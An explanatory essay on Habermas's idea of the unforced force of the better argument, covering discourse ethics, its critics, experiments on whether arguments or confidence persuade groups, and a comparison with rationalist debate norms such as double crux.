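# Habermas's "unforced force of the better argument" as a norm for discussion

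## What did Habermas mean by the unforced force of the better argument?

Jürgen Habermas (18 June 1929 – 14 March 2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist who taught for many years in Frankfurt. His writings have appeared in more than forty languages (Müller-Doohm, *Gegenwartstheorie*, 2026). As a child he had operations for a cleft palate and struggled to speak fluently. He thought this might partly explain his interest in communication, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*.

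In much of his work, Habermas held that people who argue seriously take for granted that the better argument should decide, not anyone's power or rank. He called this "der zwanglose Zwang des besseren Arguments", the unforced force of the better argument (some translators prefer "forceless force"). The German sounds like a contradiction because "Zwang" means compulsion and "zwanglos" means free of it.

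An example mostly resolves the paradox. Someone insists that a shop is open, then reads the closing time on the door. Nobody forces her to change her mind, and she could argue that the sign is out of date or walk off. But if she has no argument against the sign, she can't simply decide to find it unconvincing. Habermas meant this force that a good reason has on someone who is free to reject it.

The unforced force of the better argument is weaker than the phrase may suggest. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas followed the philosophers Charles Peirce and Stephen Toulmin in holding that the arguments that advance knowledge are rarely strict deductions, since a valid deduction adds no new information. They are explanations and justifications, which a listener can understand and still reasonably resist. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), Habermas also wrote of the "weak force of epistemic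 reasons", meaning that a person may be convinced of what is right and still do something else.

### From the coffee house to the ideal speech situation

Habermas described the idea before he used the phrase. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) traces how private people in Britain, France and Germany began to meet and discuss books, and later governments. London had about 3,000 coffee houses by the first decade of the eighteenth century, and in the Paris salons the sons of princes talked with the sons of watchmakers. In the chapter *Social Structures of the Public Sphere*, Habermas wrote that such company "disregarded status altogether". The guests behaved as equals despite their unequal standing outside the room. He argued that "the authority of the better argument" could hold out against social hierarchy only if people met on these terms.

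Habermas did not believe the coffee houses had lived up to this ideal. For one thing, they admitted only men. But he thought an ideal people profess in public has effects even while they fall short of it, because others can then take up the claim.

In the early 1970s Habermas moved from history to language and asked what anyone who argues must take for granted. In an early essay from this work, *Vorbereitende Bemerkungen zu einer Theorie der kommunikativen Kompetenz* ("preparatory remarks on a theory of communicative competence"; Habermas, 1971), he called the conditions that arguers presuppose the "ideal speech situation": open access, an equal chance to speak, sincerity and no coercion. At this stage he also held, in Greve's (2026) summary, that a statement was true if people would reach consensus on it under those conditions.

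The linguist Gisela Zifonun pointed out in *Eine Kritik der "Theorie der Kommunikativen Kompetenz"* (1975) that no real discussion meets the conditions, so a sceptic can suspect any real agreement of being a false one, and nobody can say when "all others" would agree. She concluded that the formula came close in practice to an unhistorical idea of absolute truth. By 1998 Habermas had come to accept that a statement may have every available justification and still be false. On this view, the better argument is the best guide people have to the truth, but it doesn't guarantee it.

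Habermas had nearly reached the famous wording by 1973, when he described discourse as talk in which "no force except that of the better argument is exercised". He added that people who start arguing about a norm "unavoidably suppose an ideal speech situation", meaning that they argue as if they were in one, whether or not they believe they are.

### What a speaker vouches for

On Habermas's account, the force of an argument starts with something speakers do all the time without noticing. When a doctor tells a colleague at the end of a shift, "The patient in bed four has had her antibiotics, so go home," she vouches for three things: that the statement is true, that it is right for her to send him home, and that she means what she says. Habermas called these validity claims. (Zurn, in an overview of Habermas's thought, lists a fourth, that the remark is comprehensible.) The doctor offers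 no evidence for any of them, but she implies that she could give reasons if her colleague asked. He can dispute each one by replying that the patient hasn't had the antibiotics, that the doctor doesn't set his hours, or that she just wants him out of the way.

Habermas made it sound more certain than it is that there are exactly three such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* cites a critic, Dorschel, who pointed out that people also reject remarks for their volume or style, and the entry treats the threefold scheme as an assumption that Habermas never really argued for. The idea of the better argument depends little on the number of claims, but it does require that a speaker owe reasons and that the listener be free to refuse.

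The doctor has other ways to get her colleague out of the building. She could threaten to report him, promise him a free weekend, or lie about the patient. These are examples of strategic action, which means getting a result from someone by influencing them instead of convincing them. Habermas thought strategic action was parasitic on honest talk. This is easy to accept for lying, since a lie works only if the listener takes it for a sincere statement. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove it for strategic action in general, and several object that he wrongly pictured strategic actors as selfish. A union negotiator, for example, can bargain hard for other people. Still, convincing someone differs from pressuring them, even if neither is more basic.

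Most validity claims pass without comment because people share much background knowledge and habit, which Habermas called the lifeworld. When one of the two doctors rejects the other's claim, they can drop the matter, one can pressure the other, or they can argue it out. If they argue, they temporarily stop acting on the disputed claim and examine it. Habermas called this discourse. It is much narrower than conversation, since it covers only argument about a disputed claim that aims at agreement based on reasons. He called that agreement a rationally motivated consensus.

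### The rules, and a dispute over night shifts

Discourse has rules, and Habermas sorted them into three levels. At the bottom are those of logic: speakers must not contradict themselves, and must use their words consistently. Next come sincerity and accountability. A participant asserts only what she believes, and on request either justifies it or explains why she won't. The third level protects the process from coercion, repression and inequality, and here he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In plain words, Alexy's rules are these:

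- Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion, put forward any assertion, and voice attitudes, wishes and needs.
- Nobody may stop a speaker from using these rights, whether by pressure from outside or by pressure that works within the speaker.

Habermas offered this as a sample and never drew up a full list.

Suppose the chief physician of a hospital department proposes that the junior doctors take all the night shifts. The juniors are on one-year contracts, and each autumn the chief decides which to renew. When the chief asks for objections at the staff meeting, nobody raises any, and the proposal is adopted.

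The juniors were in the room, nobody forbade a question, and the proposal was consistent. But the juniors kept quiet because of their contracts, so the meeting broke the rule against coercion, even though the chief made no threat and perhaps never thought of one. It also broke the rule of sincerity, since a junior who thinks the rota unfair and says "fine by me" does not mean it.

The case is different if a committee on which the chief has no seat decides contract renewals, and a consultant offers the juniors a reason. The consultant says that they need practice in handling emergencies and get it at night, with a senior doctor a phone call away. One junior doubts this and asks how many emergencies came in at night last year, and whether the day shift would teach as much. The department looks up the figures, which support the consultant, and the juniors agree. If the figures had not supported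 the consultant, the juniors could have rejected the reason without any penalty.

The juniors agree to the same rota in both meetings. In the first, they would have changed their minds if someone else had signed the contracts, and in the second, if they had heard a better argument.

A third way to reach the same rota is to pay for it. If the juniors take the nights in return for more money, each side has its own reason for accepting. Habermas called this a contract ("Vereinbarung"), as distinct from an agreement ("Einverständnis"). He did not object to bargains as such, but in 1973 he argued that a compromise is justified only if the parties have roughly balanced power and there is no common interest that argument could have brought out. He called any other compromise a pseudo-compromise. Juniors who bargain with the person who renews their contracts would hardly meet the first condition.

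### The two principles of discourse ethics

Habermas built a moral theory, discourse ethics, on agreement of this kind. Its discourse principle (D) is that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in discourse. The principle of universalisation (U) specifies what they would have to agree about. A norm is valid when everyone affected could accept, together and without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values if people generally followed it.

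Under (D), the juniors' consent at the second meeting is not enough, because the rota also affects the nurses who work beside them, the patients they treat at night, and the doctors who will join next year. Under (U), the participants must consider how the rule would affect everyone. If one junior is a single father with no childcare at night, the consultants have to look at the rule from his position, and he has to look at it from that of a patient who needs a rested surgeon in the morning. If he could not freely accept the consequences, the rule fails, even if everyone else votes for it. A version that exempts him, or puts the consultants on one night in six, might pass.

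In his later work, Habermas applied (D) to all norms, including laws, and (U) only to moral ones. A rota is partly a matter of convenience, so (U) applies to a dispute about one only to the extent that the dispute is about justice.

(U) is modeled on Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will a rule as a law for everyone. Kant thought that each person could carry out the test alone. Habermas replied that this works only where people live similar enough lives to imagine each other's situations. Otherwise, they have to ask each other. In practice, nobody can assemble all the people whom a norm affects. Somebody must speak for the absent patients, and critics say that the more participants speak for others, the closer a real discussion comes to one person thinking alone. The critics have a point in principle, but in the hospital, the childcare problem came out because the man who had it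 was in the room.

### Why critics reject the proof of (U)

Habermas wanted to show that even a moral sceptic has to accept (U), and he started from the rules of argument. If denying a rule produces what he called a performative contradiction, then arguers already rely on that rule. The standard illustration of such a contradiction comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining but I don't believe it." The sentence could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert it, because anyone who asserts that it is raining implies that they believe it. "We convinced the juniors that the rota was fair by forbidding them to speak" has the same defect, because forbidding people to speak does not convince them.

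In a 1973 essay, his colleague Karl-Otto Apel used the test to try to give a minimal ethics an "ultimate" justification directly from the preconditions of communication. He reasoned that a sceptic who argues against the norms has accepted them by arguing. Habermas backed away from this, although he had apparently made the same attempt in a first manuscript of his own book on the subject. In his view, the test identifies the rules of argument but does not justify them, and no moral norm follows directly from them.

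So in 1983 he proposed to derive (U) from the rules of discourse together with a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. Hardly anyone thinks the derivation works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names only one possible exception among his followers, William Rehg.

At the hospital meeting, the chief could follow every rule, hear everyone out and answer every question, and still wonder afterwards why the juniors' sleep should count for as much as the consultants' when the rota goes up. This is the gap between the rules, which bind people only as participants in an argument, and (U), which is about how they should treat each other once the argument is over.

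Habermas came close to granting this in 1998, while answering the charge that his proof was circular. He wrote that the presuppositions of argument are not "normative" in the moral sense, and that open access to a discussion does not imply that any norm of action binds everyone. This answers the charge but makes (U) harder to derive from the rules. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, by contrast, thought (U) redundant and wanted to support (D) with openly moral premises, namely respect for everyone and equal reciprocity. Her argument is more candid, but a sceptic can escape it by rejecting those premises, which Habermas had hoped to prevent.

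Habermas weakened his position gradually. First he reversed the order of proof, starting from (D) instead of inferring it from (U). By 1998 he was calling (U) "a proposal arrived at abductively", meaning a hypothesis adopted because it best explains how people who no longer share a religion or a way of life can still settle moral disputes with reasons. He still sketched a derivation from the presuppositions of argument, but he claimed only that it made (U) plausible, and he said that it needed support from a theory of how modern societies developed. That theory has also been criticized, including by Amy Allen, who argues that it assumes European modernity is the more advanced stage.

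The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the growing number of premises as a tacit admission that the original proof had failed, which seems fair. The failure does less harm to the unforced force of the better argument than to the moral theory built on it, because someone can accept that arguing presupposes freedom from coercion and still deny that a whole morality follows. Even a successful proof of (U) would not have shown whether power and status ever stay out of an argument.

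### A name he regretted

Habermas also came to regret the term "ideal speech situation". In an interview, Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas's *Kommunikative Vernunft* (2016), he called it "ganz irreführend", quite misleading, because it reified what it named. A set of assumptions had come to sound like a thing, as though somewhere there were a perfect seminar room that real debates failed to resemble. (He dated the term to 1972, but Zifonun had found it in the texts of 1971.)

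Habermas said the name made people forget the main point, which was the role these assumptions play in ordinary conversation. People who speak to each other suppose that they are talking about the same things in the same world, that the other person means what she says and is answerable for it, and that only good reasons count. Some of this is often false, but people suppose it anyway, and doing so lets them coordinate their actions even when they have separate plans. They leave their reasons unstated until somebody rejects what they say, and then they have to give them.

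Habermas drew a comparison with elections, saying that nobody would take part in one without supposing that every vote counts. This is an idealisation, but voters need it, and where experience keeps contradicting it, more of them abstain or support populists.

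## Can arguments win assent without help from power and status?

Jelica Šumič-Riha objected in *Rationalität in der Argumentation* (1988) that Habermas gives no way to tell which argument is better. Without one, no one can know whether the better argument won a discussion. Habermas measures an argument by the soundness of its reasons and says that their soundness shows in whether the argument can convince a participant. So an argument convinces because it is better, and it is better because it convinces. She complained that he adds only that the argument's force is not that of strict logical deduction.

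She then tried to fill the gap with a theory from the French linguist Oswald Ducrot. On this theory, arguments get their force from commonplaces that speakers of a language share, typically of the form "the more x, the more y". Suppose a nurse says, "Dr. Weber has been here for twenty years, so she should choose her shifts first." This convinces listeners who take for granted that longer service gives a stronger claim. It persuades them as soon as they understand it, and they rarely notice that they are relying on a commonplace. Nobody has forced them to agree, but Šumič-Riha denied that they are free, because their community settled beforehand what would sound convincing to them, and so the force of the better argument might come from a shared prejudice.

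Habermas can reply by distinguishing what a society accepts ("soziale Geltung") from what is valid ("Gültigkeit"). A shared prejudice produces only acceptance, whereas a valid argument would also have to satisfy impartial people outside that society. Šumič-Riha agreed that he needs this impartial standpoint but pointed out that no actual participant occupies it. People who argue have to imagine a judge who cannot err, and in her view this judge guarantees their agreement only as long as they believe in him.

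The reply does clear Habermas of simple circularity. One can usefully define red cloth as cloth that looks red to people with normal sight in daylight, because anyone can check the light without first knowing the color. Similarly, one can check whether people could speak freely and whether they heard the objections without first knowing which argument was better. Agreement reached under bad conditions then counts for little. But good conditions do not guarantee a good argument. If everyone at the meeting believes in seniority, nobody will question it, however free they are to do so. The best protection is to let in people who don't share the belief, provided the others listen to them.

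### Foucault and the patient's word

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) doubted that conditions could ever allow arguments to win assent without help from power. In his studies of asylums, clinics and prisons, he described how power shapes what people count as knowledge and whom they regard as competent to speak. When a psychiatrist and a patient disagree about whether the patient is ill, the psychiatrist's word carries more weight, even if she makes no threats. In an interview from the last year of his life, Foucault called it utopian to imagine communication in which truth could circulate without constraint. He did not think relations of power were bad in themselves, but he wanted laws, habits and practices that would keep domination to a minimum.

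Habermas answered that anyone who argues that every argument is an effect of power commits a performative contradiction, because they still ask readers to accept this claim for the reasons they give. *Foucault's Ethics of Power* describes a similar charge by the philosopher Charles Taylor. He argued that Foucault's histories seem to "bring evils to light", so they imply some good that people have lost or never had. Taylor thought the goods were freedom and truth, but Foucault would not endorse them.

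This works against anyone who says that argument is nothing but power. It works less well against Foucault's position in the late interview, where he wanted less domination and so already had a standard for judging power. The remaining disagreement is about whether it helps to imagine a discussion with no domination at all.

Foucault's warning also applies to the juniors who kept quiet about the night shifts. Even if they did not fear for their contracts, they might have learned in training that nights are naturally junior work. They would then have no objection to hold back, and an observer who checked the meeting for coercion would find nothing wrong.

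### Fraser on setting status aside

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that the coffee-house pretense of equality usually helps people of higher status, because those who have agreed to ignore status can't easily complain when it affects the conversation. She thought it better to raise inequalities openly. She also argued that subordinated groups need their own publics, or "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example was the American feminist movement, with its journals, bookshops and conferences. Women there worked out terms such as "sexual harassment" and then brought them into the wider debate. Without a name for a wrong, it is hard to make a claim about it that others can examine.

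Habermas conceded much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had tended to assume that each country has a single public, and he admitted that he had neglected the publics of the common people. In his later work, he described many overlapping publics, with people carrying topics from one to another. The political public sphere comes closest to being a universal public. Habermas compared it to a sounding board for problems that affect everyone, and to a filter that lets through contributions in the general interest.

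The concession improves Habermas's theory, because separate publics can supply objections that a like-minded group lacks. The rules of discourse also let anyone question any assertion, including the claim that everyone present is equal. Fraser's complaint about setting status aside therefore counts more against how people behaved in coffee houses than against the rules. A harder criticism to answer, which the encyclopedia attributes to Joan Landes among others, is that the bourgeois public was built on the exclusion of women, rather than leaving them out by chance. If so, admitting women later would not be enough, since the habits of discussion would still suit the people who formed them.

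### Who sounds reasonable?

In *Communication and the Other* (1996), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that deliberation favors speech that is assertive, calm and general, and that moves in order from premises to a conclusion. Educated middle-class men tend to learn this way of speaking. A person who gets angry or tells a story may seem less reasonable even when she has the better point. Young wanted to keep argument and add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to it.

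In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that some people get less of a hearing even when they speak exactly as the norms demand, because listeners discount them for who they are. As an alternative, she proposed testimony, in which people describe their own experience without first having to look for common ground.

Habermas's rules don't require a calm voice, and a story can be a reason, as the single father's childcare problem was at the hospital. Jan-Werner Müller (2026), in *What Jürgen Habermas leaves behind*, recalls that Habermas wanted public spheres to be "wild", even "anarchic". But this applies to the informal public. Parliaments and courts have strict procedures, and someone usually has to turn a story into a general reason before it can have an effect there. Young's objection still has force at that step. Sanders's objection is partly a factual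 claim about who gets listened to, so answering it requires evidence.

### Mouffe and the defense of the ideal

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks consensus is the wrong goal, whereas Fraser, Young and Sanders wanted a fairer hearing. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that any consensus is the temporary result of one side's dominance and always excludes something. In her view, calling it rational conceals the exclusion and makes the losers look unreasonable. She thinks democracy should instead turn enemies into adversaries, who go on fighting but accept each other's right to fight. Margaret Kohn also criticizes the pursuit of consensus, noting that theories of deliberative democracy, for all their variety, make rational consensus the guide for politics.

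Habermas treated agreement as the aim of argument, not as its guaranteed result. Critics often say he promised that free discussion would end in consensus, a description Müller thinks is unfair.

Habermas also defended the ideal more generally, as a standard for exposing distortions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this method in his first book, where he reconstructed the ideal of the bourgeois public to criticize the publics of modern democracies. He called that public both an "ideal" and an "ideology", so he knew it could serve as a disguise. On this defense, someone who complains that a consensus silenced women or the poor appeals to the norm, because she objects that people could not take part as equals.

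The defense is strong against Fraser, Young and Sanders but weaker against Mouffe, who can say that exposing one exclusion only leads to another. She is surely right about some conflicts. A country can't both permit and forbid abortion at twelve weeks, and whatever it decides, many citizens will live under a law they reject. But people can still ask whether the losers had a hearing, and Mouffe herself needs a question like this to distinguish an adversary the majority outvoted from an enemy it shut out.

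### Habermas's own reputation

People who profess an ideal may come to believe that they live up to it. Jacques Derrida accused Habermas of this. Visker relates that some of the thinkers Habermas criticized in his lectures on modern philosophy said he had not read them. Derrida wrote that "the most violent infractions of the elementary rules of discussion" are always committed in the name of an ethic of discussion. "Always" is an exaggeration, but if Habermas did criticize books he had not read, he broke a rule he had helped to formulate.

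In *Habermas, democratic discourse, and class*, written a few days after Habermas's death, Lisa Herzog (2026) recalls coming to university as an outsider to academic philosophy. She sensed a tension between what Habermas wrote about the better argument and the almost cult-like status he had among many younger people, who mentioned him the way they mentioned Kant or Hegel.

When a student cites Habermas in a seminar, the others can't easily tell whether the reason or the famous name persuaded them. Someone who grew up among academics at least knows which names people defer to, but a newcomer may mistake that deference for agreement with a reason she has failed to understand, and keep quiet.

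Habermas doesn't seem to have encouraged this deference. Müller writes that he paid close attention to the people he talked with, whatever their academic rank, and that he considered the cult of genius a harmful German tradition. But the deference came from other people, so his good manners could not remove it.

### Argument and confidence in experiments

Psychologists have mainly used puzzles to test whether good arguments persuade people. In the Wason selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants say which cards they need to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many choose the vowel and the even number. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. When people work alone, about 10% to 20% get it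 right. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 70% to 80% got it right after discussing the task in small groups.

The groups may have done better because someone explained the answer well. But people who have the right answer also tend to be surer of themselves, so the others may have followed the most confident person. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate the two explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

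In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems and then read an argument from another participant. The researchers printed these arguments with no sign of who had made them or how sure that person was. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

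The second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the correct argument, and 62 of those could then explain the solution correctly. The more confident half were no less likely to change their minds than the rest.

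Trouche and colleagues also ran a control that bears on Šumič-Riha's objection. They changed the question so that "nobody can tell" became the correct answer, and showed people the same argument, which was now invalid. Only one of the 26 people with the correct answer gave it up. Since the argument almost never persuaded people when it was invalid, its wording alone cannot explain why it persuaded them when it was sound.

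The other two experiments put people face to face. In Neuchâtel, 98 students solved the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the students included in the analysis, the share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had found the solution beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of them, a single student persuaded companions who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

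French ten-year-olds behaved in much the same way on two arithmetic problems, where 14 of 15 groups with a correct member adopted the correct answer. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only 8 of 13 such groups got it right, and the most confident child often won with a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that children who understood the problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate whose answer seemed obvious.

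Some earlier studies had found a larger role for confidence. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs took that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson (2013) found one reason. Participants who alone had the right answer but were unsure of it often did not speak up, so nobody in their group made the better argument.

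Exchanging reasons matters a good deal. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive solution spread through large groups when members could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Who talks on a jury

None of these experiments included a high-status member such as a chief physician, and the participants were mostly classmates or strangers. Studies of juries and citizen groups come closer to the situations that worried Sanders. In *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957), Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins had mock juries of twelve deliberate on civil cases. Men and people in higher-status occupations talked more and had more influence than women and people in lower-status ones, and their fellow jurors also thought them more competent.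 This doesn't prove that worse arguments won, since the jurors who talked more may have had more to say. But it would be surprising if the quality of their arguments followed occupation and sex so closely.

The rules of a discussion can reduce inequality in who speaks. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), asked 94 groups of five people to discuss how a society should distribute income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Where women were few and the majority decided, women spoke much less than men. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously. If four men need the consent of the only woman in the group, they have a reason to hear her out. The gap also disappeared under majority rule when women were numerous. Sanders was therefore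 right that formal permission to speak does not produce an equal hearing, but the result also supports Habermas's view that people can use the norm to find a distortion and then do something about it.

### Why a puzzle is not a political dispute

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles on which arguments were most likely to beat confidence, because the answers could be demonstrated to anyone who accepted the terms. On questions of perception or general knowledge, where demonstration is harder, confident people have more influence. The psychologist Asher Koriat (2012) showed that one can reproduce the outcome of a group discussion of such questions by combining the members' separate answers and giving more weight to the confident ones. If disputes about justice are more like these questions than like the Linda puzzle, confidence will probably matter more in them too.

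Discussion also does little to correct a mistake that everyone in the group finds plausible. People often accept an invalid argument because they already believe its conclusion. In Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso's *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, 239 Argentinian undergraduates judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better at judging invalid arguments. That is roughly what one would expect if no group member had a motive to doubt a conclusion they all liked.

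People who solve a puzzle together also share the goal of finding the right answer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help most when group members have common incentives but disagree. In politics, people often disagree because their incentives differ. A consultant who accepts the juniors' argument about the rota will have to work nights.

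One group in Neuchâtel refused to answer yes to the Linda puzzle, even though one of its members had solved it. The group argued that "married" and "not married" do not cover everyone, since a widow or a person in a civil union might fit neither description. The researchers thought this defensible and left the group out of their analysis, which they could do because they knew which answer they were looking for. Disputes about abortion or taxation are often about the terms themselves, such as who counts as a person or what counts as a fair share. Researchers cannot repeat the Linda control on such disputes, because they would first have to agree on which arguments were sound.

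## How do rationalist debate norms compare with Habermas's?

LessWrong is an online forum whose members, known as rationalists, try to form more accurate beliefs, often using probability theory. Many of them also write on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *The Craft And The Codex*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls that the community began with the idea that reasoning is a skill to train, like a martial art.

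The rationalists' best-known posts on argument don't cite Habermas. They draw on probability theory, the psychology of bias and the habits of people who argue well, so the similarities aren't a sign of his influence. Habermas asked what people take for granted when they argue with each other, while the rationalists mostly ask how a person can end up with fewer false beliefs, but they arrive at some of the same rules.

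### Argument and the speaker's standing

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, published in December 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to trust the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, a listener who can follow the arguments has little reason to prefer the geologist.

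Yudkowsky assumed that true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and that experts believe the claims because they know the arguments. An expert's opinion is then a clue to arguments the listener hasn't heard. Once he has heard them, the clue adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

For example, suppose there is a good argument for 80 out of 100 true claims and 20 out of 100 false ones. An expert who goes only by the arguments endorses 90% of the claims that have a good one and 10% of the rest, which makes 74 true claims and 26 false ones. Someone who knows only that she endorses a claim should therefore think it 74% likely to be true. Someone who has seen a good argument for it should think it 80% likely. Learning that she endorses it too should not change that estimate, because the claims with good arguments that she endorses include 72 true ones and 18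 false ones, which is still 80% true.

Coffee-house guests were supposed to ignore status for the sake of equality, whereas Yudkowsky would ignore it because it is redundant once the argument is known. But by "authority" he meant a trusted expert, which leaves out people with the power to punish, the case that worried Habermas most. The junior doctors kept quiet because they were afraid, not because they took the chief's rank as evidence that the rota was fair.

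Yudkowsky also accepted that authority never loses all its weight, because an expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument take decades of experience to judge. He would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than himself, even if they said the same thing. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to show it. An early reader raised the bigger difficulty that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Outside a few technical fields, then, listeners rarely know an argument fully enough to ignore who is making it.

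### A weapon that favors the truth

In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), Alexander described violence and rhetoric as symmetric weapons because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Logical debate is asymmetric because it is "stronger in the hands of the good guys" (quoted in Yoav Ravid's *Asymmetric Weapons*, 2021). People who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by being stronger or luckier, and their opponents may have that advantage next time.

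Alexander said this held in ideal conditions, which might never occur in real life. Both people had to choose the conversation, respect each other and look for the truth together, with no crowd cheering them on. These conditions resemble Habermas's ideal speech situation, except that Alexander was describing a conversation between two people and Habermas had a whole public in mind.

Alexander and Habermas also value argument for different reasons. Alexander recommends it because it tends to help whoever is right. For that reason alone, propaganda would be preferable if it spread a true belief faster than any argument could. Habermas would still object that the propaganda had manipulated its audience rather than convinced them.

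Two years later, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander wondered whether debate sometimes leads people away from the truth. At fifteen he thought minimum wages obviously helped the poor, at twenty that they obviously hurt them, and at twenty-five that they probably helped. At thirty he knew of large reviews of the research on both sides and was confused. If the easy arguments on a question mostly point one way and the hard ones the other, people who think about it a little more may become more wrong.

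Alexander's examples from psychiatry are more troubling for Habermas. Some autistic people make repeated flapping movements and can't say why. A psychiatrist can easily argue them into admitting that the movements do more harm than good, and they then avoid that psychiatrist. They may have a good reason that they can't put into words. Habermas's rules let anyone voice a need, but a need that nobody can explain will usually lose to a clear argument. Young made a similar complaint on behalf of people who don't argue in the approved style. Alexander advises leaving people alone if they do something odd that hurts nobody, even when they can't defend it.

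### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a technique called double crux for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. In a double crux, the two people disagree about the same claim, and each would switch sides on the main question if they were wrong about it.

Suppose one person thinks that schools should require uniforms, because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks uniforms do nothing of the kind but would support them if they did. To find this out, they go through five steps:

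1. They find a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case.
3. Each looks for their own cruxes, and they compare the results.
4. Each imagines the shared crux turning out true and then false, and checks whether their opinion would really change.
5. They repeat the process until they reach something they can look up or test.

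People who use double crux to discuss uniforms don't have to end up agreeing about them. Duncan Sabien says in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, that they have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements. He also says the technique had not yet been formally studied when he wrote the chapter, so the case for it rests mainly on the experience of people who use it.

In the second hospital meeting, the junior who asked for the emergency figures was looking for a crux, the reason someone's view depends on. Habermas requires participants to be sincere but says little about how to find that reason. People who want to win have a motive to hide it among ten others so that their opponent wastes time on the wrong ones. Double crux gives them a way to stop doing this.

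Double crux works best on questions of fact, but even then people can end up searching their own beliefs for a crux when they should open a textbook. One reader complained that a group he knew had argued about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them had studied medicine. CFAR also asks participants to assume that almost any well-defined question has a clear answer. But if two people agree on the effects of uniforms and one cares more about order while the other cares more about self-expression, they may have nothing left to look up. Habermas's principle of universalisation was meant for disputes of this kind, though it doesn't guarantee an answer either.

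### Written guidelines

In 2023 two members of the rationalist community wrote down rules for discussion. Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* asks people not to say straightforwardly false things, to separate what they saw from what they inferred, and to state how confident they are. It also asks them to make claims that others can check, or to admit when they can't. This is close to Habermas's rule about justifying assertions on request.

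Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* comes closer to Habermas's rule against coercion. Bensinger says people should answer an argument with a counterargument, never with threats or by publishing someone's private details. They should avoid social pressure, treat each other as peers, and try not to win by means that would work just as well if they were wrong.

Sabien and Bensinger justify their rules by results. Sabien listed thirteen people he considered unusually good at discussion, including Yudkowsky and Bensinger, and described what they did differently. Bensinger appealed mainly to hard-won experience. Habermas thought that anyone who argues has already accepted the rules, whereas Sabien and Bensinger can only tell a newcomer that discussions go better this way. Their claim is more modest and easier to test. But Sabien judged the thirteen people himself, and they came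 from his own circle or near it, so his rules may partly reflect how that circle likes to talk.

A reader of Bensinger's post objected that phrases such as "my model of you says you believe X" sound pretentious or baffling to outsiders, and that a dishonest opponent can easily outmaneuver someone who debates this way. Bensinger replied that people can follow all ten of his rules without jargon, and that the rules help people from different backgrounds understand each other. He didn't design them to defeat dishonest opponents. His reply is a fair defense of the rules themselves, but newcomers also encounter the habits of people who already follow them, such as using jargon.

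### When it makes sense to resist an argument

Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend who complained that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that people should accept a conclusion if someone proves it to them. Alexander nodded along, and in his 2019 repost he recalls realizing only hours later that this "would be a terrible idea".

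He once read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him convincing. Then he read the rebuttals and found them just as convincing, and other cranks persuaded him of theories that could not all be true. He concluded that his finding an argument about ancient history convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. A person in that position does better to ignore the argument and keep the standard view.

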